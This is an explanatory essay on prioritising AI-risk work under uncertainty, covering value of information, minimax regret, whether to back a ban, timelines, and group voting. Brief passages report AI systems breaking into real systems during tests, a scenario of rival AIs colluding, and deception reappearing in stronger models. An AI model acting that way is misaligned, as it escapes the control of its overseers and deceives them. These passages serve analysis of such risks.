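Suppose again that S is certain, and that a donor gives H a probability of 0.5. Each unit of money has an expected value of 6 if spent on defence and 5.5 if spent on research, so the donor picks defence if they have to choose now. If they could learn whether H is true first, they would pick research if it was true and get 10, or defence if it was false and get 8. The average is 9, so learning the truth is worth 3 for each unit of money they have to spend. It is worth most to a donor at the switching point, and only 0.6 to one who gives H a probability of 0.1, because they would probably choose defence anyway.

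Real tests are sometimes wrong. At H = 0.5, a test that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, is worth 1.7 units, but one that is right 53% of the time is worth nothing because neither result would move the donor's estimate past 0.54.

The cruxes in the previous section were *belief cruxes*, which change a person's view of the conclusion. A claim can do that and still have no bearing on what the person should do. In the example, the values of learning each claim are:

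| Reader | Learning S | Learning H |
|---|---|---|
| Soon, hard | 0.25 | 1.36 |
| Soon, easy | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Late, hard | 0.70 | 0 |
| Late, easy | 0.57 | 0 |

The two readers who expect AI to come late would presumably worry much more if they learned that alignment would fail. They would still fund institutions first, whether H is true or false. Alignment difficulty is therefore a belief crux for them. Their decision crux is timelines, even though both are fairly sure about those.

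Decision cruxes can also have almost no effect on beliefs about risk. A donor who learns that the best alignment group already has all the money it can use should give elsewhere, but has little reason to revise their forecast of catastrophe.

### Falling returns and choices that are hard to undo

The example treats every unit of money as equally useful, which is reasonable only for small amounts. Suppose each unit spent on research is worth 10% less than the one before. For the "soon, hard" reader, the first unit is worth 7.73 and the sixth 4.56, just below the 4.62 that a unit of defence is worth. This reader should put five units into research and the sixth into defence. An order of priority shows where the next unit should go, and it depends on what everyone else has already spent.

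A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* found a mistake of this kind. To estimate each person's impact, the post gave the alignment field a 10% chance of averting disaster in some scenarios and divided that by the number of people in the field. But 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of 1,000. If 500 had a 7% chance and 1,000 had 10%, the average researcher would contribute 0.01 percentage points, but each of the last 500 would add only 0.006.

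Irreversible choices deserve extra caution when the uncertainty behind them will be resolved later. The donor who gives H a probability of 0.5 expects 6 from committing now and 9 from waiting to learn whether H is true, so waiting is better unless the delay reduces the money's value by more than a third. The same reasoning applies to adopting technology. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if its harms are irreversible.

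In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the choice of when to launch superintelligence. He supposes that nobody knows whether a finished system has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, a 99% chance, or something between, and that developers can run imperfect safety tests as they improve it. In his model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. He points out that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, which is also true of any decision crux.

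### Precision that the evidence can't support

In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried the calculation with real numbers. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* estimates how much good one new researcher would do, measured as donations to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which save a life for a few thousand dollars. The main inputs were:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
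|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Fall in that risk per doubling of research | 5% | A forum comment |
| The researcher's contribution | 1.7 of about 15,000 researcher-years | Partly data on Norwegian academics |
| Share of it that nobody else would have supplied | 30% | The student's judgement |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion | Birth rates and assumed extinction risks |

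The answer was $5.1 million a year. In May a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's estimate had been 25%, about 33 times the 0.75% in the post, and that the post also credited the group with a forecast of AGI timelines that didn't exist. The student no longer knew where the 0.75% had come from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The mistake was enormous, but it didn't change the recommendation. The student was comparing research with earning money to donate, and hardly anyone can donate $5 million a year, let alone 33 times as much. Two objections from readers matter more. One thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The student suggested modelling this as a 90% chance that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the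 risk by 10%, which gives an expected cut of 8%. If both chances were 50%, the expected benefit would be zero, however high the stakes. Other readers objected to the list of options, because a rich donor could fund AI safety instead of GiveWell's charities. One reader thought that far less than $1 million a year spent this way would do as much good as the $5 million.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any use of such probabilities in public policy. They argue that forecasters have no similar past events to learn from and no reliable theory to reason from. They think a good record on other questions doesn't help much. To show why, they imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it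 would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom based on a forecast, and they think nobody can supply that justification here. They don't object to companies or private donors using the numbers.

Readers who do use them can at least check how large an error in an estimate would change the order. For the "soon, hard" reader, research stays first unless its values are at least 40% too high. The "late, easy" reader should be much less confident, because an error of 17% in the values for institutions would put defence first.

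### Choosing by regret

People who distrust the probabilities can choose by regret instead. An option's *regret* in a given case is how much less it is worth than the best option for that case. If only S is true, research is worth 1 and defence, the best option, is worth 8, so the regret of choosing research is 7.

| | S and H | S only | H only | Neither | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
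| Defence | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | **6** |
| Institutions | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The *minimax regret* rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, in this case defence.

The rule also works when we are unsure whose credences to trust. Across the four readers, the largest shortfall in expected value from the best option is 3.4 for defence (reached for the "late, hard" reader), 5.3 for research and about 6 for institutions. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this approach to climate policy. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each of 100 economic models, then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models.

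*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people confuse minimax regret with *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Both rules favour defence here, but they would give different answers if the donor also had a safe option worth 3.5 in every case. Maximin would favour the safe option, because defence can be worth as little as 3. Minimax regret would still favour defence, because the safe option has a regret of 6.5 if S and H are both true.

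Spending half the money on research and half on defence gives a maximum regret of 3.5, which is lower than that of any single option. Defence alone has a maximum regret of 6.

The drawback of avoiding probabilities is that a far-fetched case counts as much as a likely one, and someone still has to decide which cases belong in the table. Dominitz and Manski describe two ways to get this wrong: ruling out cases without good reason, which they call "incredible certitude", and keeping too many cases because of a nihilism that ignores credible evidence.

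### Does a small chance of extinction justify a ban?

Kendiukhov argues that because the stakes are astronomical, a non-negligible probability of doom is enough to justify supporting a shutdown of AI development, even for someone far less than 99% sure. On this view, a reader who rejects most of the case for AI risk but gives extinction a 1% chance should still support a shutdown.

The argument is strongest without the astronomical stakes, since it then doesn't depend on how much unborn generations count. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones applies this kind of analysis to AI. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. During the Covid-19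 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

Jones derives a rule for the best share of income, s, to spend on reducing the risk:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. He suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a value of 180 years of consumption for the rest of a person's life. Multiplying these gives 0.018, so the best share to spend is about 1.8% of GDP. In his full model, the best share is usually at least 1% a year, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

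So a small probability can justify a large effort, and dismissing AI risk merely because catastrophe is unlikely is a mistake. But Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Justifying a ban requires further claims.

One claim is that the ban would be worth its cost. Suppose it cost each person $1,000 a year for ten years. If a life is valued at $10 million, the ban would have to cut each person's risk of death by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worth it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median concerned participant's final risk estimate was 20%, so the ban would have to remove only one two-hundredth of that risk. The median sceptic's final estimate was 0.12%, so it would have to remove more than four-fifths. At $10,000 a year, the ban would not be worth its cost on the sceptic's estimate even if it removed the risk entirely.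 How large a risk must be to count as "non-negligible" therefore depends on the cost of the ban.

Bostrom thinks the loss from a ban could be far greater, because superintelligence might cure ageing. His simplest model compares launching it now with never launching it. If people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, launching raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the threshold is 33%. These figures count only people alive today. In his models that allow for a delay, a short one is often best. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he would not endorse this focus on existing people all things considered. Someone who cares equally about future generations would accept a much longer delay to make extinction less likely. His calculation shows that large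 stakes can also be a reason against a ban.

Critics also say that a ban won't happen. Kendiukhov rightly answers that feasibility is not the same as desirability, but a priority depends on both. In the example, suppose a working ban would be worth 5,000 if S and H are true, and each unit of campaigning raises the chance of a ban by one in a thousand. Campaigning is then worth 5 per unit in that case, half as much as research, although the ban would be far better than anything else on the list. Someone who thinks campaigning is three times as effective should put it first.

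A country can pause alone, but perhaps not for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this case, and the rival overtakes the paused leader after about 12 months. That figure is close to an assumption, since the model's settings were chosen to make the rival catch up in 12 months.

A ban might also make things worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways for a pause to backfire. Development could move to secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A pause that came too early could discredit a later one. Suppose a ban halves a 1% risk if it works and doubles it if it backfires. It reduces the overall risk only if the chance that it works is above two-thirds. Astronomical stakes don't change that threshold, because they also multiply the harm from a ban that backfires.

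Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers replied that if forecasts are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor claim, they can't be confident in this one either. The reply is fair, so both sides need evidence about what a ban would do. A probability of doom doesn't provide that evidence, because it estimates the size of the danger without estimating how any policy would change it.

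The remaining objection is that if extinction is bad enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs any ordinary harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Shulman and Thornley object that one prominent argument from the value of future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't base their policy on it.

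This objection is weak against someone who puts the risk at 1%, since people routinely insure their homes against much less likely disasters. It is strong against someone who thinks the risk is one in a trillion but supports a ban given the stakes, because nobody can tell whether the right figure is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, or whether a ban would raise or lower the risk.

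## What follows from four common positions of partial agreement

The four readers in the last section are fictional, but real people also accept some claims about AI risk and reject others. The four positions below represent many of the views between accepting the whole case and rejecting it.

### Powerful AI is near and alignment is manageable

Someone who expects powerful AI soon and expects it to do what its owners want should worry about who its owners will be. Terrorists might use it to design pathogens, a small group might use it to seize power, and states might go to war to stop a rival from getting too far ahead.

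MacAskill holds something like this view. He expects AI to greatly speed up its own development, has put the existential risk from AI takeover at 1–10%, and thinks people are likely to spoil the future even if alignment goes well. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), he and Mia Taylor consider a future in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 and AI does not take over. Taylor gives a 24% chance, and MacAskill 20%, that fewer than 20 people then end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. For other catastrophes, such as war or an engineered pandemic, their figures are 3% and 1.5%. By these estimates, concentrated power is a much higher priority than misuse by terrorists. But the estimates cover only catastrophes that damage the long-term future, so someone who cares most about preventing deaths in the next ten years might reverse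 the order.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, also argues from short timelines, but he concludes that the pressure to race is too strong to resist and that the United States and its allies should win the race. A national project might keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would also give very few people enormous power. Many measures against misuse have this drawback. For example, restricting the best models to a few trusted companies hinders terrorists but helps would-be dictators, and releasing the models openly has the opposite effects.

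Critics say that defence against other people's AI is worthless if the defender's own AI is misaligned. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes a scenario in which Chinese and American systems, each meant to guard against the other, make a deal. The priorities in this position therefore depend heavily on the belief that alignment is manageable. People who hold that belief would have good reason to change their minds if a developer trained deception out of one model but found it again in each stronger one.

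### Alignment is very hard and powerful AI is distant

If alignment needs fundamentally new ideas but powerful AI is at least 20 years away, basic research that may take a decade to produce results becomes more attractive, as does slow work on institutions. Forethought lists outreach to students, support for junior politicians who may later reach national office, and help for AI safety research in China. Donors can also save money to give later. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Over 18 years, that growth would multiply its resources by 5.6 to 55 times, although a movement can easily fade in that time.

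Few people who have published numbers hold this position. Of the ten reviewers of Carlsmith's report cited earlier, four gave at least a 70% chance that alignment is the harder task. All four also gave at least a 65% chance that the relevant AI will be possible by 2070. The three reviewers who put that chance at 30% or less gave at most a 40% chance that alignment is the harder task. Wallace's reasoning offers a possible explanation, which is that if nobody can build such systems without understanding their goals, a long wait also makes alignment easier.

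Waiting has other drawbacks. Taylor and MacAskill expect authoritarian governments to have more influence over AI that arrives later, and a longer wait means more years in which a war or pandemic could happen first. Evidence from 2026 on how fast AI is improving has also made this position harder to defend. It would be easier to defend if progress stalled for a long time or if AI kept failing at work that is hard to check.

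### Superintelligence is doubtful but the harms are real

Narayanan and Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to keep improving and to transform the economy over decades, but they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They argue that AI does good or harm only when people use it, and that adoption takes time. Electric dynamos did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and workplaces around them. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

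The policy that follows is *resilience*, the capacity to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor describe four groups of measures:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts in government and requiring transparency from developers
- building early warning systems and defences, requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers
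- encouraging competition, open models and a variety of regulators

They think the first three groups will help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that the measures in the last group could make a superintelligence harder to control, but would pursue them cautiously anyway. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because if the world relies on a few models, everyone is exposed to the same flaws.

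The AI Futures Project objects to six claims in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of the objections in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), but declined to reply point by point because they thought the two sides were mostly talking past each other.

**Adoption will be slow.** The AI Futures Project thinks the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users, not on cautious hospitals and courts. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures often include trivial uses. In one survey, the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Even if they are right about doctors, the AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on fast adoption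 by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few of the usual barriers, and Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay doesn't cover military AI.

**The outside world limits how fast AI can improve.** Self-driving cars took over two decades because they had to learn from real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the limit is how much AI learns from each example, which could improve. One reader objected that teenagers may be reusing abilities that evolution gave them. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation, so self-improvement is not a crux for them. But they say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. METR's estimate that AI is already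 speeding up Anthropic's research should therefore make them somewhat less confident.

**AI will not far exceed people who use AI.** Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of what is possible should be the human level. It also argues that the vagueness of "intelligence" doesn't rule out AI having far more of it, since "size" is also vague and a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never proposed a biological limit. They argue that people's abilities grow with their tools, and that extra computation helps little in forecasting, unlike in chess. Their prediction about forecasting has held so far, because the best AI systems are about as good at it as the best people.

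**Control is enough without alignment.** Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on ordinary engineering methods, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each system access only to what it needs. The AI Futures Project agrees that these methods are useful while AI is close to human level. It thinks that using them against a much more capable AI would be like using a good password against Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still check whether their own staff are working for the enemy. The guide maintains that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard. The 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests count against that, because a leading developer's controls failed, but the incidents don't show that better controls would fail too.

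**Catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk.** Narayanan and Kapoor mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and compares the distinction to the reasoning of people who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic was still unproven. For someone deciding how much to spend on protection now, a 2% chance counts the same whether or not the risk is speculative. The distinction matters more for research, because a question is more worth investigating if its answer can be discovered. Their essay recommends something close to this. It makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy and doesn't explicitly tell governments to ignore the risk.

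**Planning for what comes later is useless.** Narayanan and Kapoor say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have planned for electricity. The AI Futures Project lists problems that earlier action would have eased, including climate change and antibiotic resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detailed scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. They are instead turning their agent-testing project into an early warning system meant to detect when AI agents cross important thresholds. Such a system is a reasonable substitute for prediction if its warnings leave enough time to act.

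The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" despite their disagreements, and the two teams have since published a joint statement of what they agree on.

A reader can also accept only part of the normal-technology view. According to the guide, the view's economic argument is that better AI won't remove the barriers to adoption, and its safety argument is that AI can be controlled without being aligned. These arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. A factory manager might expect AI to change manufacturing slowly and still fear what a system could do inside an AI company.

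Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining their view with its main rival, the fast-moving *AI 2027* scenario, risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". That is a fair warning about merging the two into a single picture of the future, but it doesn't apply to someone who gives 60% probability to one and 40% to the other. This person can support the first three groups of measures without hesitation, but whether to support releasing open models is a harder decision. If releasing them is worth 3 in a normal world and −10 in a world where superintelligence is possible, someone should favor release only if they are at least 77% sure that the world is normal.

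People can also support the same policies from opposite premises. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because avoiding delays to defence matters even more when a technology is abnormally powerful.

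Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities improve quickly, so a breakthrough in ability would not by itself change their minds. Rapid adoption in work where mistakes have serious consequences would be much stronger evidence against their view.

### The danger is real but a worldwide ban is not the answer

Shlegeris and MacAskill both take AI takeover seriously and reject an immediate halt. MacAskill recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down at the most dangerous stage. People may reject a ban for different reasons, which lead to different priorities.

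| Objection to a ban | What to do instead | What would weaken the objection |
|---|---|---|
| It is unworkable | Develop ways to verify agreements, and start with smaller ones | Inspections that work, or serious talks between the United States and China |
| It is premature | Agree in advance on what would trigger a halt | AI that crosses one of the agreed thresholds |
| It is harmful | Help careful developers stay ahead, and strengthen defences | Good evidence that a halt would bind careless developers too |

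The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, has proposed a treaty for people who think a ban is premature. States would commit now to a pause that begins only if AI reaches specified dangerous abilities. MacAskill's doubts are partly about whether slowing AI would do harm. He is unsure whether AI should go faster or slower now, but leans slightly towards faster. He reasons that if AI starts to improve itself sooner, a shortage of chips will hold it back more, and that society will recognize the danger earlier.

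One reader told MacAskill that such "easier wins" are not wins, because they would not bring the risk below 50%. But ten measures that each removed a tenth of the remaining risk would cut it by 65%, whether it started at 10% or at 95%. The objection therefore holds only if small measures do almost nothing when alignment is very hard. Someone who came to believe this would have much less reason to prefer small measures to a ban.

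### Matching strategies to forecasts

A December 2024 analysis compares three strategies for governing transformative AI, which it defines as AI that can do any economically or scientifically relevant task a person can do remotely.

- **Cooperative development:** several developers work under national and international rules, and use AI to build defences before dangerous uses spread.
- **Strategic advantage:** the United States or an alliance takes control of its AI companies, in law or in effect, and tries to get there first.
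- **Global moratorium:** states jointly slow or halt development above a certain level, largely by controlling chips.

The result is a heat map with timelines on one axis and alignment difficulty on the other. In words, it looks roughly like this:

| | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy:** current methods are enough | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if only two or three years remain | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
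| **Moderate:** experimental methods are enough | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stricter rules, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| **Very hard:** new approaches are needed, or nothing works | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race to build advanced AI, because nobody can control the result. If alignment is easy and advanced AI is close, the main dangers are misuse and hostile rivals, which a dominant country might contain. If advanced AI is more than 20 years away, ordinary regulation and research have time to work.

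Two assumptions limit the map's usefulness. The first is that the reader would be about equally happy with all three strategies before considering timelines and alignment, which the authors admit is unrealistic. Someone who thinks a race would probably cause a war should still oppose strategic advantage in the top left cell, just less strongly than elsewhere. The second is that every strategy is feasible in principle, including good-faith cooperation with China. The authors do not think all three are equally likely to happen, and they rank cooperative development as the easiest to enact and a moratorium as the hardest.

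A reader choosing what to work on needs to put both assumptions back in. The value of campaigning for a moratorium depends on the chance of getting one, and a failed attempt could slow the most careful developers more than the rest. States can also move from cooperation to either of the other strategies, but an arms race is very hard to stop once it starts, which gives people who are unsure of their position on the map a reason to start with cooperation.

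On the map, strategic advantage is the recommended strategy for people who think powerful AI is near and alignment is manageable. Those who most fear concentrated power should hesitate, because this strategy concentrates power more than either alternative. The map is less useful to readers who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor, because it was made to compare ways of handling a kind of AI that these readers expect to arrive without sudden effects.

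Two years have passed since the analysis appeared, so some readers now belong in a different column. Someone who expected transformative AI in early 2031 had about six years left then and has just over four today. If that person thinks alignment is easy, the favoured strategy has changed from cooperation to strategic advantage, even though their beliefs have stayed the same. Forecast timelines have also shortened. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. That would put them at the far left of the map, where the analysis rules out cooperative development because the incentives to race or break agreements are too strong.

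In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four leading AI companies, according to the AI Futures Project. These contracts are a small step towards strategic advantage. A moratorium is now a more definite proposal because MIRI has published a draft treaty with numerical limits, but the draft is still far from an agreement.

### Where effort counts most

Some people argue that everyone should concentrate on short timelines, because the risk of AI takeover is higher if AI comes soon and few people are ready for it. Forethought disagrees. It defines *leverage* as the impact a person can expect to have if a given timeline turns out to be true. For work against AI takeover:

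leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI does not take over

Preventing a takeover is worth less if the people who remain in charge waste the future. Taylor and MacAskill estimate the second term by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on no takeover and on the earlier items in the list. The table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second, for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated.

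| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values having power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| All four | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

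(Forethought gives Taylor's last total as 14%, but the four figures multiply to 16%.) Taylor's totals are about four times MacAskill's, mainly because they disagree about values, but both find 2035 the most promising date. The choice between dates depends on the ratio between each person's totals. Suppose someone could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point if AI research is automated by 2035. They would have more leverage on 2027 only if they could cut the risk in that case by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

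Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now probably meet that condition. Donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should give more weight to AI arriving around 2045. Their work is useful only if AI does not take over, and Taylor and MacAskill think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives late.

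These conclusions are tentative. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note and some of the inputs as "illegible guesses", and says it might have ranked the dates differently on another day. It rates 2045 lower mainly because it expects China to have more influence then, so a reader who disagrees about China may get a different order.

Leverage also leaves out how likely each date is. Suppose someone assigns a 40% probability to 2027 and 20% to 2035. On MacAskill's figures, they should focus on 2027 if they could cut takeover risk in that case by more than about 0.75 points for every point they could cut it in the 2035 case, which is half the earlier threshold. Someone can therefore accept Forethought's whole argument and still work on short timelines because they think those are much more likely.

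In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney recommends weighting an action's effects in each timeline by that timeline's probability. Even people with identical credences should then specialise in different timelines. An employee of a leading AI company can do a lot if AI comes very soon, while a school student should mostly prepare for later dates.

### Do actions depend on timelines at all?

In *Why AGI Timeline Research Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argues that different AGI timelines mostly don't change what should be done. He accepts that a forecast of one year calls for different actions from a forecast of a hundred. Within a more reasonable range, he thinks the same things need doing as soon as possible: better risk assessment, coordination between developers, serious regulation, basic safety research, and getting capable people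 into companies and governments. He invites readers to send counterexamples.

One reader pointed out that if an expensive project is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the project's value. Brundage agreed that funding a preferred AI company could be such a project. Another reader thought there was an 85% chance that encouraging a security mindset in existing AI companies is more promising if AGI comes before 2030, and an 80% chance that building an AI safety community in China is more promising if it comes later. A technical researcher wrote that timelines set the deadline for research, and guessed that 25–50% of AI safety researchers would find better forecasts useful for choosing problems.

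Brundage's list of worthwhile actions holds up fairly well, but it doesn't show how to divide money and time among them. A government can support both safety research and university courses whatever AI timelines it expects, but it may still need a forecast to decide which gets the next million dollars. Brundage has since become more favourable to forecasting for a different reason. He thinks most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, so if it is urgent, someone has to explain convincingly why.

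The date that matters for a plan may also come before AGI. The blog Multiplier proposes defining timelines by when people will make the most important decisions, rather than by what AI can do. A law that takes effect a year before AGI is of little use if companies and governments have already made the choices it was meant to influence.

### Urgent reasons for a slow plan

A common mistake is to use short timelines to justify a plan that only works if timelines are long. Suppose a donor believes AI will determine humanity's future within five years, and so rushes to fund a programme for school students who will start doing research in 12 years. If the forecast is right, the students will start too late, which is a reason to fund something else.

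The same programme can make sense for someone who is less sure. Suppose it is worth 20 if the important decisions come late (more than 12 years away) and nothing if they come soon (within five), ignoring the dates in between. A faster project is worth 4 if they come soon and 1 if they come late. With a 90% credence in "soon", the programme has an expected value of 2 and the faster project 3.7. At 80%, the values are 4 and 3.4. The programme is the better choice below about 83%, so a donor who puts 80% on "soon" can still be right to fund the students, but should say that the reason is the 20% chance that the decisions come late.

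One way to check a plan for this mistake is to imagine becoming more confident that AI will arrive soon. If that makes the plan look worse, short timelines can't be an argument for it. One of Brundage's readers gave the similar example of a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect, which loses more than half its value for someone whose median forecast for AGI is 20 years away.

People also make the opposite mistake. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who abandon a promising project because it might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. They treat the median of a forecast as a deadline, although AI has a 50% chance of arriving later and many projects do some good before they are finished.

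## Deciding as a group whose members accept different claims

Suppose a three-member panel advises a government on whether to halt AI development. All three agree that the panel should back a halt if powerful AI is near and alignment is failing, and not otherwise. They disagree about the two claims:

| | AI is near | Alignment is failing | Back a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
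| Sam | Yes | No | No |
| Tess | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the panel accepts both reasons for a halt and still rejects the halt. Legal scholars first noticed this problem, called the *discursive dilemma*, in courts with several judges. One majority can find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant broke it, while only a minority holds the defendant liable.

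Adding premises makes the problem worse. If the panel also required a halt to be enforceable, and each member doubted a different one of the three claims, each claim would have majority support but nobody would support the halt. The problem can also arise across separate votes, as when a committee accepts one claim in January and the other in June, then finds in September that most members oppose the conclusion that follows.

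### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They ask three things of a voting rule:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all claims alike, so the group's answer on a claim depends only on the members' answers on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

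No rule that does all this can guarantee that the group answers every question, never accepts both a claim and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted. This holds for any group of two or more people whose questions include two separate claims and whether both are true.

The panel shows why, because two of its three members support each of the statements "AI is near", "alignment is failing" and "these are not both true". A rule that treats members and claims alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Either result is contradictory, because the three statements cannot all be true, and rejecting them all means denying that AI is near and that alignment is failing while holding that both are true.

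A group therefore has to give something up. It can let a chair decide whenever the votes conflict. It can also require a larger majority, which must be more than two-thirds when there are three questions. On a panel of three, more than two-thirds means unanimity, so this panel would reach no view on either claim or on the halt.

It can also hope that its members' views will line up. If the members can stand in a row so that the supporters of each claim are all on one side of its opponents, majority voting gives an odd-numbered group the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent. A panel whose members differed only in how worried they were would probably pass this test. This panel fails because Sam and Tess each accept a claim that the other rejects. Discussion might align their views, but FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives little reason to expect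 that, since neither side in those debates changed its views much.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The usual remedy is to give some claims priority over others. Under *premise-based voting*, the panel votes on the two claims and accepts whatever follows from them, so it backs the halt. Under *conclusion-based voting*, it votes only on the halt and rejects it.

Premise-based voting keeps a decision consistent with its published reasons, which matters to a regulator that has to defend the decision in court. Conclusion-based voting follows the members' verdicts on what to do and lets them keep their reasons private, but it leaves the group with no agreed reasons for its decision.

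In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List report another argument for voting on premises. This method is more likely to reach the correct conclusion if members are more likely right than wrong about each premise and certain independence assumptions hold. The advantage depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose each panel member is right about each claim 70% of the time, independently of the others.

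| | Premise vote backs a halt | Conclusion vote backs a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims are true | 61% | 49% |
| Only one is true | 17% | 11% |
| Neither is true | 5% | 2% |

A group that votes on premises misses fewer necessary halts but backs more unnecessary ones. If the four combinations of true and false are equally likely, both methods are right about 81% of the time.

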